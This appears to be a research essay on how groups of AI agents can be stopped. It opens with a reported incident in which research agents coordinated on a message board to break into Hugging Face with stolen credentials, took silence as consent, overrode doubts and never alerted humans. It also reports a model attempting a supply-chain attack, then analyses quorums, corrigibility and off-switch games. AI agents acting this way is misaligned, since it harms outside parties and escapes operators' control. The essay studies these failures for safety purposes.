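One agent had gained access to an email account and considered using it to ask the owner of a private dataset for access. It worried that this might be social engineering (manipulating people to get past security), so it asked the board for "CONSENT or VETO". Another agent vetoed the idea for that reason, and the first agent dropped it.

Wijk and colleagues think the agent that vetoed the email probably took part in the attack. Its name on the board is the same, apart from a capital letter, as the name of the agent that had found the credentials and made the breakthrough at Hugging Face.

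In another case, an agent announced a higher-stakes proposal and said it would go ahead unless someone vetoed it. Nobody replied in the roughly 40 seconds it allowed, so it went ahead.

The first agent asked for an answer and waited until it had one, but the second took silence as permission. The group could therefore prevent the second agent's action only if some agent read the message, judged it and replied in time. If that takes an agent a minute, nobody can veto the proposal, however many agents are on the board. A longer deadline would have helped, but a proposal could still have gone unnoticed, because the board received an average of about ten messages and files a minute.

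Other agents took silence as permission even without a deadline. One had obtained credentials for a cloud service. It noted that there were no holds and that the board did not forbid using the credentials, and it apparently concluded that it was free to see what they gave access to.

A message from another agent could also lead an agent to set aside its doubts. OpenAI describes an agent that wanted to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system but reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent, which had no more right to authorise the action than the first, then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent carried on, noting that "GO authorization arrived!"

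In nearly all the examples from the two investigations, an agent tries to stop a particular action, such as an email, a change to a file or an experiment. The broadest appeal came from an agent that saw a private key in some logs and called on the board for urgent containment. The group could veto an email about the attack but apparently had no procedure for deciding whether to continue the attack.

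### Agents that refused

Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and decided not to take part. Another had obtained a key that could reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines. It decided to do neither because of the ethical risks, but kept using stolen credentials to explore the company's systems.

OpenAI reports several refusals but doesn't say how many. One agent called what it saw on the board "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't." According to the company, some agents took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Others only withdrew, which left the attack to the remaining agents. Refusals in Shen and colleagues' consultancy teams likewise left the work to the other agents.

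No agent is known to have alerted a human. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it, and none of them tried. Wijk and colleagues report three main reasons, based on a language model's analysis. Some agents thought reporting was not their task. Some saw no way to report, because there was no user in the conversation. Others reported the problem to the message board, which they treated as a reasonable authority.

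The second reason is weaker than it sounds, because these agents did not look for a way to report, even though their group was finding ways into several companies' systems. At least one agent could have sent an email, though only from an account it had no right to use. It considered sending an email to ask for data despite that.

Diffusion of responsibility might explain the silence, but we can't establish this without comparing these agents with agents that saw the same things alone. Anderson suggests a simpler explanation, that the agents most likely to report the attack may never have known about it. An agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat.

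### How the attack ended

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at once. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but they think an outside process probably killed them, since the agents had not discussed running out of budget together. All eleven agents that a language model had identified as the attack's most important coordinators were gone by early that morning. On 13 July, Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

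Some of those agents did not realize that anyone had stopped them. One saw an error message, assumed the service was overloaded, and decided to wait until it recovered. Another found that a credential no longer worked and reported this to the board.

The agents had also become less interested in the attack because it had revealed little about the grader. The agent that had handed out many of the assignments hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to its own task. It seems to have lost interest when others found no connection, though its transcript ends soon afterwards and it may have run out of budget. Some agents may therefore have begun to leave because the work was not going to achieve anything, when the harm to Hugging Face had not been enough to make them leave.

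Even the lockout didn't end the wider activity. Between 13 and 19 July, agents worked their way into OpenAI's own research systems. An alert on 19 July led the company to stop its ExploitGym runs, and the next day it connected them to the attack on Hugging Face. The company's full decision to stop came about eleven days after the first message on the board and took time to carry out. According to OpenAI, staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down everything that used the same family of research models, but on 29 July they found and shut down one more version.

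### An unusual model and its AI investigators

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. For these tests, OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cybersecurity requests, to measure what the models could do without them.

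The company's monitors, which check a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, did not cover these tests either. OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It also tested how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the tendency can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Nobody outside the company appears to have checked this figure, but if it is right, the incident is weak evidence of how often agents in ordinary use would do the same.

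Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read themselves, so they left much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that took part in the attack. These agents made errors that the researchers did not catch for some time. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and may have made the group look more coordinated than it was. The figure of 700 attackers and the reasons for joining come from this kind of automated classification.

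The records seem fairly complete. When the researchers picked 100 messages at random, their analysis agents traced 93 to the exact action that produced them, and 6 more to a particular agent. OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered and could remove confidential information, but the researchers say they marked any removal that mattered to their conclusions. The order of events is therefore more reliable than the counts of what agents wanted.

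### Why so many agents took part

The group may have gathered agents that would have misbehaved without it. Most found the board while looking for a way to cheat, and the 1,200 that found it were at most about 6% of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched. Agents had also misbehaved alone. On 8 May, before any message board existed, an agent in training tried to break through to the internet to get files that it needed for a spreadsheet task but could not reach. OpenAI found that attempts to probe off-limits systems became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training then reinforced this behaviour.

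This explains who was on the board better than it explains what some of them gave up there. Several agents risked or ended their own runs so that others could learn from the result. One promised to take part in such an experiment, which would probably have made it fail its task, and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told it to "please honor commit". The first agent was reluctant to throw away its remaining budget, but decided that "continuity and fairness says go". The researchers could not confirm that it went through with the experiment. On Gilbert's account of joint commitment, the second agent was entitled to complain, and its complaint may have kept the first in a project that it should have left.

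These sacrifices were also partly selfish, though. Agents that had seen the flag believed the grader would fail them whatever they did, so they thought they had little to lose. One that agreed to end its run early reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero." Another knew that the attack was outside its task but continued, writing, "However task impossible, peers doing it." The transcript doesn't make clear whether either reason would have been enough alone. Anderson also thinks that agents may have been easy to influence because the others' example justified what they were already doing.

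Training may have made the agents more willing to follow each other. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication began when models carried over habits from multi-agent training, in which they delegate work to other agents. The communication became more frequent during the training run. The agent that tried to postpone its sacrifice had first agreed to it, reasoning that "We should obey collective." OpenAI had also trained the research model during the weeks when the earlier message board existed, so the model may have learned that such boards were worth looking for.

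But these agents sometimes disobeyed, ignoring some holds and rejecting the email. Only 25 of the 100 in the sample mentioned an assignment or the division of labour as a reason to join. Wijk and colleagues had no mandate to study how training produced the behaviour, so the case for this explanation depends mostly on OpenAI's own analysis.

#### A similar case with Claude Mythos 5

In early August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had also coordinated without authorisation. According to Anderson's summary, the model attempted a supply-chain attack during cybersecurity tests, pressuring the maintainer of an open-source project to try to get malicious code into software that other people use. Copies of the model also coordinated across separate test runs through public code repositories and used accounts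 that other agents had created.

Anderson considers this coordination less serious than the coordination among OpenAI's agents. But the model went further in one respect, since OpenAI's agents vetoed even a polite email to a stranger.

The comparison could help test the training explanation. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably trains models to work as subagents too, but this is unconfirmed. If both companies do, subagent training could have produced both cases, and changing it might help. If only OpenAI does, the behaviour probably has a more general cause, such as training that rewards models for succeeding by any means, which Anderson would find more worrying.

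On current evidence, impossible tasks and a willingness to cheat best explain how the agents came to the board, and the board let them do together what they probably could not have done alone. It is unclear how many would have attacked Hugging Face without the others' example. An experimenter could find out by giving lone agents the same impossible task and stolen credentials, and telling only some of them that hundreds of others had already joined.

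### Whether such groups become more ambitious

Anderson argues that groups of rogue agents will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them, for three reasons. First, an agent with an ambitious goal needs more resources than it has, so it is more likely to get stuck and recruit others. Second, agents in a group may occasionally acquire new goals, and an ambitious goal spreads more easily because it gives its holder more reason to seek influence. Third, when people or accidents break up such groups, those with the most persistent goals are the most likely to survive.

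Anderson calls the evidence from the July incident mixed. The agents looked for help after they got stuck, as his first reason predicts. But they got stuck because their tasks were broken, and their goal was only to pass a test. He expects that more capable agents will mostly get stuck on ambitious goals. However, agents with modest goals would still get stuck on a test with impossible questions.

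The board came back after OpenAI wiped it, which supports his claim about persistence. Persistence alone doesn't show ambition, because an agent can pursue a small goal stubbornly.

The incident counts most clearly against the idea that goals grow within a group. As Anderson himself points out, the agents stayed focused on their evaluation. Nearly all the agents in the sample joined the attack to learn about the grader, and support for it fell when they learned little.

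The agents' methods did become more ambitious. In two thirds of the sample, agents wanted infrastructure or credentials that the group could use, and OpenAI describes agents that stopped thinking about their own tasks and collected whatever access might help the group. One noted that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary". If such agents had begun to want access for its own sake, that would be the kind of drift Anderson predicts. But a group with a narrow goal also has reason to collect access that may be useful later, and five days of messages are too few to show which explanation is right.

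## One coordinator or many equal members

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had organisers, but apparently none of them had the authority to end the attack. Putting one agent in charge of the group is an obvious remedy, but whether it helps depends on what that agent has authority over.

### What a group can centralise

*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of groups of language-model agents, classifies their organisation as centralised, distributed or hybrid. But a group can centralise at least three separate things: information about the whole group, the assignment of work, and the authority to stop.

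The company could have every agent report its requests to one agent, which would then know that the group is sending the overloaded server 1,200 an hour. But that agent can't reduce the load if it can't make the others slow down. The company could instead appoint a dispatcher that gives each new job to whichever agent is free. The dispatcher may never see the server's load, and the better it keeps all twenty agents busy, the more reliably they overload the server. Or the company could let one agent pause the group, but that agent won't know when to do so if it doesn't know the load.

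A dispatcher that can assign work but has no authority to stop the agents can only withhold new jobs. The agents will carry on with the ones they already have.

In one experiment, Anthropic mixed the two structures differently when it asked 45 agents to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents shared a forum and chose for themselves where to look, but a separate arbiter agent made the final decision on whether each finding was new and valid.

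### Four rules for stopping

Suppose each of the twenty agents can check whether the group has breached its limit. An agent notices a breach 90% of the time, and raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is none. The agents judge independently.

The company can let one coordinator decide, require all twenty to agree, let any one agent stop the group, or set a *quorum*, which is a minimum number of votes for stopping. If the group needs $k$ votes, and each agent votes to stop with probability $p$, then

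$$P(\text{stop}) = \sum_{j=k}^{20}\binom{20}{j}\,p^{\,j}\,(1-p)^{20-j},$$

where $p$ is 0.9 during a breach and 0.05 otherwise.

| Who can stop the group | Stops a real breach | Halts needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinator | 90% | 5% |
| All 20 together | 12% | Practically never |
| Any one agent | Practically always | 64% |
| A majority (11 of 20) | 99.999% | About once in two billion checks |
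| A quorum of 5 | Practically always | 0.26% |

If all twenty agents must agree to halt, the group fails to stop 88% of real breaches because at least one agent misses them. If any one agent can halt the group, it never misses a breach, but with hourly checks it would halt needlessly in nearly two hours out of three. A majority vote misses about seven breaches in a million. It does far better than the coordinator on both missed breaches and needless halts, even though each voter judges no better than the coordinator.

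The majority rule works only if most of the agents check the load. If only ten do, the group can never reach the eleven votes it needs to stop. With a quorum of five, those ten agents would still catch more than 99.9% of breaches.

A vote also takes time. If the fifty email agents need three minutes to vote, they send another 300 emails in the meantime. The company could avoid this by letting any agent pause the group while a quorum decides whether to stop it for good. With three-minute pauses and one check an hour, false alarms would pause the twenty server agents for about two minutes an hour.

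The table assumes that the coordinator sees no more than anyone else. On the server, it might see the total load, which it would only have to compare with 1,000. Twenty votes from agents that can't see the load may be less reliable than one reading of it. Voting is more useful when the signs of a breach are ambiguous and when different agents see different parts of it.

#### Copies that make the same mistake

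The majority does so well because a mistake by one agent says nothing about what the others will do. Copies of one model may not be like that. Suppose that on some share $s$ of occasions all twenty copies reach the same judgement, as if one agent had decided for all of them, and that they judge independently the rest of the time. The chance that the majority misses a breach is then

$$P(\text{miss}) = 0.1\,s + 0.000007\,(1-s).$$

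| Occasions on which the copies judge alike | Majority misses a breach | Majority halts needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.0007% | Practically never |
| One in ten | 1% | 0.5% |
| Half | 5% | 2.5% |
| Always | 10% | 5% |

If the copies judge alike on one occasion in ten, the majority misses about 1,400 times as many breaches as before. If they always judge alike, a vote among twenty copies is exactly as reliable as a single agent, and all the rules in the first table give the same result.

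Nobody appears to have measured how often copies of a model miss the same breach, but Anthropic found that copies make very similar choices. When it asked each agent in a swarm to create something impressive, more than half built either a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic images) or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to each other.

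Using different models would make the votes more independent, but the agents can lose that independence by talking to each other. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) plants an error in one agent's instructions and tracks how many others adopt it. In the paper's model, an agent becomes more likely to adopt the error with each colleague that repeats it. If each colleague alone would persuade it 20% of the time, five would persuade it $1 - 0.8^5$, or 67%, of the time.

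The company could therefore ask for votes before any discussion. But in Anthropic's experiment where each of four agents held a different decisive fact, the agents had no chance of choosing well without talking. A compromise would be to let agents share their measurements, but not their conclusions, before the vote.

### When one member can keep the group going

Sometimes a group's activity continues as long as any one member wants it to. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) analyse this kind of situation in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In one of their examples, twenty nations can each cool the planet by releasing aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but the planet still cools because one nation thinks the benefits outweigh the harms and releases the aerosols.

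The *unilateralist's curse* is the tendency for actions that any one agent can take alone to happen too often when each agent follows its own judgement. The agents in the model all want what is best for everyone, but they disagree about what that is, and the agent most optimistic about an action decides for the whole group. A shared objective therefore does not protect a group from the curse.

Let $V^*$ be the true value of carrying on, which is negative if the group ought to stop. Each of $N$ agents estimates this value with an independent random error, and carries on if its estimate is positive. If $F$ is the cumulative distribution function of the errors, the chance that at least one agent wrongly carries on is

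$$P = 1 - F(-V^*)^N.$$

Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and $V^* = -1$. One agent would wrongly carry on 16% of the time. With five agents, at least one would carry on 58% of the time, and with twenty, 97%.

Requiring all twenty agents to agree to stop produces the same curse, because one agent that misses the breach keeps the whole group going. If any one agent may stop the group, the most pessimistic agent decides, which is why that rule so often halts the group needlessly. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem in reverse.

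The curse doesn't apply to every group of agents. If nineteen of the server agents quit, the last one sends 60 requests an hour and does no harm. But if it can start nineteen new copies, the nineteen that quit have achieved nothing. Quitting also achieves nothing if one remaining agent can do all the damage alone with a stolen password. Agents whose estimates are always identical escape the curse, because they behave like one agent and wrongly carry on only 16% of the time. Correlation between estimates, which spoils a majority vote, therefore gives some protection against a single overoptimistic agent.

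#### How agents can lift the curse

Agents can share what they know, but they may still disagree afterwards. They can also correct for the curse without communicating. An agent that is about to continue should ask what it would believe if no other agent thought continuing was a good idea, since its decision matters only in that case. In the paper's example, where the true value also varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1, an agent should act only if its estimate is above 0.54 when there are two agents, or above 1 when there are four. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a reply to the paper, likewise argues that the curse depends on how agents reason, rather than being a flaw in collective action that affects them all.

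The other remedy is for each agent to keep its own opinion but leave the decision to someone else. Letting the tallest member always decide removes the curse, but the outcome then depends entirely on that member's judgement, as it would with a coordinator. In the paper's five-agent model, a majority vote came close to the best possible result, but only because the agents' errors were independent.

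Bostrom and colleagues also give a real example of a group that stopped without a coordinator. In 1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

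The paper's general advice, the *principle of conformity*, is to act alone less often, by just enough to lift the curse. Critics worry that this would have prevented some of the good that lone actors have done. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among the people with access to them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* stresses that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. They reply that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than their failures. They also accept that the principle would make things worse in a group that already discourages its members from acting alone.

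If agents that tend to follow the majority applied a principle of conformity equally to stopping and continuing, one agent that had detected a breach would defer to nineteen that hadn't. But a needless pause usually does little harm and is easy to undo, while a breach may do serious, lasting harm. An operator therefore has good reason to apply the principle to an agent that would continue alone, but to let an agent that would stop at least pause the group.

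### Learning the total without a coordinator

A group of equal agents can't vote sensibly on whether it has passed a limit if no agent knows the total. The agents could share their figures and add them up, but the sum may be wrong when work moves between them.

Suppose a company wants its agents to have at most 90 jobs open at once. Agent A has 50, B has 30 and C has 20, so the group has 100. Then B hands 10 jobs to A, and C hands 5 to A. If A reports before these jobs arrive, and B and C report after sending them, the figures are 50, 20 and 15. They add up to 85, so the group appears to be within the limit. If A reports after receiving all 15 jobs, B reports before sending its 10, and C reports after sending its 5, the figures are 65, 30 and 15, which add up to 110.

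Chandy and Lamport (1985), in *Distributed Snapshots*, solved this problem for computers that can only exchange messages. Their method assumes that no message gets lost and that messages from one agent to another arrive in the order in which they were sent. It uses a special message called a marker. Here is how the three agents would use it:

1. C hands 5 jobs to A, which leaves C with 15. While these jobs are on their way, A starts the snapshot. It writes down its own 50 jobs and sends a marker to B and to C.
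2. Before the marker reaches B, B hands 10 jobs to A, which leaves B with 20.
3. A's marker reaches B. B writes down its 20 jobs and sends a marker to A and to C.
4. The 5 jobs from C reach A. A has written down its own total but has not yet received a marker from C, so it notes these 5 jobs as "in transit". It does the same with the 10 jobs from B, which arrive just before B's marker.
5. A's marker reaches C. C writes down its 15 jobs and sends a marker to A and to B.
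6. Once every agent has received a marker from both of the others, the snapshot is complete.

The agents then share their notes, which list 50, 20 and 15 jobs of their own and 15 in transit, for a total of 100. The three agents counted their jobs at different moments, but *Distributed Systems* (Leue, 2001) explains that the messages in transit always account for the difference. According to *Global State and Snapshot Recording Algorithms* (Kshemkalyani and Singhal, 2008), any member can start a snapshot, so the group needs no permanent coordinator.

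By the time the agents have shared their notes, the total may have changed. Chandy and Lamport therefore recommend snapshots for detecting *stable properties*, which remain true once they become true. "The group has sent more than 10,000 emails" is a stable property because the number sent can't fall. "The group has more than 90 jobs open" may no longer be true when the agents learn of it, since they may have finished some of the jobs. Snapshots therefore work better for limits on a cumulative total than for limits on a rate or a current load.

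The number of markers also grows quickly with the size of the group. If every agent can message every other, three agents need 6 markers, twenty need 380, and 1,200 need about 1.4 million.

#### Finding out that the work has ended

Agents' reports can also give a false picture of whether any work is left. B may truthfully report that it is idle, then receive a job from C, which then truthfully reports that it is idle too, even though B is now working. In 1980, Edsger Dijkstra and Carel Scholten published a method for detecting when work that starts with one agent and spreads to others has finished.

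Each agent must acknowledge every job it receives, and it counts the jobs it has given to others that they haven't yet acknowledged. When a job wakes an idle agent, the agent waits to acknowledge that job until it has finished all its work and its count is zero. It immediately acknowledges any other jobs that arrive in the meantime.

1. A hands a job to B, so A's count is 1.
2. B hands part of the job to C, so B's count is 1.
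3. A hands C a second job, which raises A's count to 2. C is already working, so it acknowledges this job immediately, and A's count returns to 1.
4. B finishes its part. Its count is still 1, so it doesn't acknowledge A's job yet.
5. C finishes both of its jobs and acknowledges the one from B. B's count falls to zero, and B acknowledges the job from A.
6. A's count falls to zero. Once A has also finished its own work, it knows that no work is left anywhere in the group.

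This gives A information about the whole group but no authority over it. If C crashes, A waits forever, like the helicopters that waited for their scout. And if the goal is to complete as many jobs as possible, A's count may never reach zero, because the method only detects that the work has stopped, and something else has to stop it.

### How honeybees stop each other

Honeybees have a working form of distributed stopping. When a swarm leaves its hive, several hundred scouts search for a new home. A scout that finds a site returns and performs a waggle dance to recruit other scouts to visit it. Seeley, Visscher and colleagues (2012) studied how scouts end each other's dances in *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms*. To send a stop signal, a scout butts her head against the dancer and vibrates for about a fifth of a second.

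A dancer usually doesn't react to a signal at once, but each signal makes her more likely to stop. In close-up recordings of 40 dancers, 23 received signals, an average of 4.7 each. Those 23 stopped dancing about 36 seconds after the first signal.

The researchers then gave two swarms a choice between two identical nest boxes, on an island with no natural nest holes, and marked the scouts from each box with a different colour. While the scouts were still choosing, dancers received 237 signals from marked bees, 213 of them from scouts of the other box. Once enough scouts supported one box, dancers received 185 signals from scouts of the other box and 210 from scouts of their own, so the bees were discouraging dancing in general. The researchers think this helps to gather all the scouts before the swarm flies off. In their mathematical model, signals between scouts of different sites also prevent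 a deadlock when both sites are equally good.

The bees in effect use a quorum without anyone counting votes. A single mistaken bee has little influence, because a dancer stops only after several signals. (The study recorded natural signals and did not produce artificial ones. Its evidence that they cause dancers to stop is that they cluster near the end of a dance, even in long dances.)

These signals end the recruiting, and the swarm then carries out its decision. Foraging bees use them more to stop harmful activity. A bee attacked at a food source returns to the hive and directs stop signals mainly at nestmates that visit the same source, so the colony sends fewer bees into danger. *Hive Minded* adds that stop signals among foragers probably came from bees that did not themselves know the food had changed. Both warnings and false alarms could therefore spread beyond the bees with first-hand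 knowledge.

An operator could copy this by having each agent pause once it has received stop messages from five different agents within a minute. However, scouts learn about a site by visiting it, while copies of one model may all send a mistaken signal at once. The agents would also need a way to check who sent each message. In the July attack, anyone could post on the message board under any name, so one agent could have sent all five messages.

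### What experiments with current agents measured

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They used nine models and six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, software repair and planning in the game Minecraft, and gave every arrangement the same computing budget. In independent teams, agents worked alone and a program joined their results without comparing them. In centralised teams, a coordinator divided the work and checked the results. In decentralised teams, members debated with each other. Hybrid teams had a coordinator, but members also messaged each other.

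| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Error amplification | Average number of turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | 7.2 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 17.2 | 11.4 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 7.8 | 26.1 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 4.4 | 27.7 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 5.1 | 44.3 |

Kim and colleagues estimated error amplification from the records of the runs, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause. Their figure of 17.2 for independent teams is not a ratio of failure rates. Those teams failed at 63.0% of the tasks and single agents at 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.2. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites the error amplification figures in support of a theorem on why a coordinator that sees all the workers' results can catch more errors. But the same theorem shows that $n$ agents with independent errors can multiply the failure rate by at most $n$. Kim and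 colleagues tested teams of up to nine, so the factor of 17.2 must measure something other than failure.

The independent teams did badly because nobody checked their results. A coordinator doesn't have to do the checking, since the teams that debated completed slightly more tasks than the centralised ones. The effect of a coordinator also depended heavily on the task. A coordinator raised the success rate in financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1%, but halved it in Minecraft planning, from 56.8% to 28.2%.

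In a much larger test of coordination, Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build an online fantasy game in 12 hours. It told some groups simply to form teams and gave others a list of teams to form. In the remaining groups, it named one agent chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it. The prompts made little difference, and all the games were bad. The choice of model mattered more. Groups of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 merged only a small part of their code into the shared project, and larger groups did worse. Groups of Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but mainly because the agents avoided working in each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and merged most of their code.

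Neither experiment measured whether groups stopped when they should have. The coordinators in Kim and colleagues' framework may decide when a run ends, but the study scored success, cost and errors. Anthropic's groups ran for a fixed 12 hours, so the chief executive never had to decide whether to stop. The chief executive's prompt also centralised only the assignment of work. Its small effect is therefore weak evidence about an agent that can see the group's total and halt everyone.

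Anthropic's experiment recorded how three copies of a model, with no coordinator, ended a harmful fight over a program's language. The researchers counted a truce only if all three agreed to it. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of 120 runs, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or not at all. In many of the truces, the agents removed their malicious code and asked a human to intervene.

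Unanimous agreement can work in a group of three when the conflict harms every member. It would be harder to reach among twenty agents that are harming only outsiders, because each agent would first have to notice the harm.

### The case against a coordinator

A coordinator is a single point of failure. If it misses a breach, the group keeps running no matter how many workers noticed, unless they can stop the group without the coordinator. If it crashes, workers that continue by default may keep running. It is safer for workers to stop when they haven't heard from the coordinator for a minute, but then a connection lost for that long also interrupts their work.

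A coordinator that runs on the same model as its workers may share their blind spots. If its operator judges it by how many jobs the group completes, it has a reason to interpret an ambiguous sign as harmless.

The choice of model can make this worse. In a web-browsing test, Kim and colleagues found that strong workers under a weak coordinator did better than weak workers under a strong one, in all three model families. An operator who followed this result to save money would have the weakest model in the group decide when to stop.

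A good coordinator can also increase the overshoot by making the agents work faster. Suppose it organises the fifty email agents so well that each sends three emails a minute instead of two. If news of the limit still takes three minutes to arrive, the group overshoots by 450 emails instead of 300. The coordinator reduces the overshoot only if it shortens the delay by a larger factor than it speeds up the work. For example, if it can halt every agent in one minute, the overshoot falls to 150.

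An operator could get most of the benefit of a coordinator by dividing its powers. One agent would assign the work. Another, running on a different model and with no stake in the number of jobs, would track that number and could halt the group. Any five workers could also halt the group without asking either agent, and only a human could restart it. The group could then still stop if the agent assigning work failed or assigned too much.

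## Stops from outside the group: human approval and fixed limits

A human outside the group could also decide when it stops. For this to work, either the agents have to ask before they act, or something has to halt them whether they ask or not. Researchers call an agent *corrigible* if it is willing to let a human correct it or switch it off. Even if a company made each of its twenty server agents corrigible, the group could still act without waiting for a human.

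### When one agent waits for a human

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a single agent that can act immediately, ask a human first, or switch itself off. The agent wants whatever is best for the human but isn't sure what that is.

Suppose an agent is about to delete some old files. It thinks there is a 60% chance that nobody needs them and a 40% chance that somebody does. If it deletes them, the company gains 10 if nobody needs them and loses 10 if somebody does. Deleting them immediately is therefore worth 2 on average, while switching itself off is worth 0. If the agent first asks an engineer who always knows the right answer, the company still gains 10 when nobody needs the files but loses nothing when somebody does, so asking is worth 6 on average.

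Asking is worth less if the engineer makes mistakes. If she is wrong 10% of the time, asking is worth 5, and if she is wrong 40% of the time, it is worth 2, the same as not asking. If the agent is instead 95% sure that nobody needs the files, deleting them is worth 9, and asking an engineer who is wrong 10% of the time is worth 8.5. The agent then deletes them without asking, even though it has the same goal as the engineer.

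Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always chooses correctly, asking the human is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the agent thinks the action might be either good or bad. An agent that is certain of the action's value will ask only if the human never errs. They also say that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off.

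To model human error, they assume that a person rarely makes a mistake when a lot is at stake. The human allows an action of value $U$ with probability

$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-U/\beta}},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means more mistakes. At $\beta = 1$, the human allows an action worth 1 about 73% of the time, and an action worth 3 about 95% of the time.

Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, work out exactly when such an agent waits. If its belief about $U$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it waits if

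$$|\mu| \le \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

At $\sigma = 2$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the threshold is 4. If the agent expects the action to be worth 3, it puts the chance of harm at 6.7% and waits. If it expects 5, it puts the chance at about 0.6% and acts. If it expects $-5$, it switches itself off without asking. With a more error-prone human, at $\beta = 1$, the threshold falls to 2, so the agent that expects 3 also acts.

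Designers could make agents less sure of themselves so that they wait more often. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that an agent with more doubt than its evidence justifies is less useful, especially when it has many options. Their model also assumes that the human is the agent's only source of information. An agent that could learn the answer elsewhere might disable its off switch, find out, and then decide. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), Garber and colleagues later showed that private information can lead even an agent with the right goals to resist shutdown.

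### When two agents each decide whether to wait

The main question for Agrawal and colleagues is whether agents that would each wait alone also wait together. They look for *Nash equilibria*, combinations of choices in which no agent can do better by changing only its own choice. A group counts as corrigible if everyone waiting is an equilibrium, and if there is no equilibrium in which some agent would rather act or switch itself off than wait. (They consider only equilibria in which the agents don't choose at random.)

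In a version of the paper on Agrawal's website, Agrawal and colleagues illustrate the problem with two countries whose AI systems both detect a threat to the undersea cable network. Each system can respond at once, wait for its government, or switch itself off. The payoffs, with A's first, are:

| | B acts | B waits | B switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A acts** | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| **A waits** | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
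| **A switches off** | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

If B is off, A gets 5 by waiting and 4 by acting, so A waits when it is alone. If B waits, A gets 6 by waiting and 4 by acting, so it still waits. But if B acts, A gets 2 by waiting and 3 by acting, so it acts. The table is symmetrical, so both agents waiting and both agents acting are equilibria. The group is therefore not corrigible, even though each agent would be on its own.

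Which outcome they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. If A thinks B will act with probability $p$ and otherwise wait, acting is worth $4 - p$ to A and waiting is worth $6 - 4p$. A therefore waits if $p$ is below two thirds.

These countries are rivals. If A acts while B waits, A gets 4 and B gets 2, so each has reason to fear the other. Agents with a shared objective have no such reason. Agrawal and colleagues point out that the example is not a direct case of their general model, in which both agents and the human always receive the same payoff.

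#### The same payoff for everyone

Let $u_1$ be the value to everyone if only agent 1 acts, $u_2$ the value if only agent 2 acts, and $f(u_1, u_2)$ the value if both do. If both wait, the human chooses whether both act, only agent 1 acts, only agent 2 acts, or neither does. The human knows the true values but makes mistakes. The agents don't know the values, and may disagree about them, but each knows what the other believes.

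If the human never made mistakes, waiting for the human's decision would never be worse than acting or switching off. Agrawal and colleagues show this for agents that know all the values, but it also holds for uncertain agents, because a human who always picks the best available outcome is never worse off with more options.

It also requires the two actions to affect each other's value. Agrawal and colleagues prove that if the values add up, so that $f(u_1, u_2) = u_1 + u_2$, the group is corrigible exactly when each agent is corrigible alone. This holds for any number of agents and practically any beliefs, even when the agents disagree. If every agent strictly prefers to wait when alone, the only equilibrium is for all of them to wait.

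To see why, let $W(u) = u\,\pi(u)$ be the expected value of submitting an action worth $u$ to the human. When values add up, the human's choice among four outcomes splits into two separate decisions, one for each action, and the value of both agents waiting is

$$W(u_1) + W(u_2).$$

Agent 2's choice adds the same amount to the value of each of agent 1's options, so it can't change which option is best. This is true of two agents that tidy up files for unrelated customers.

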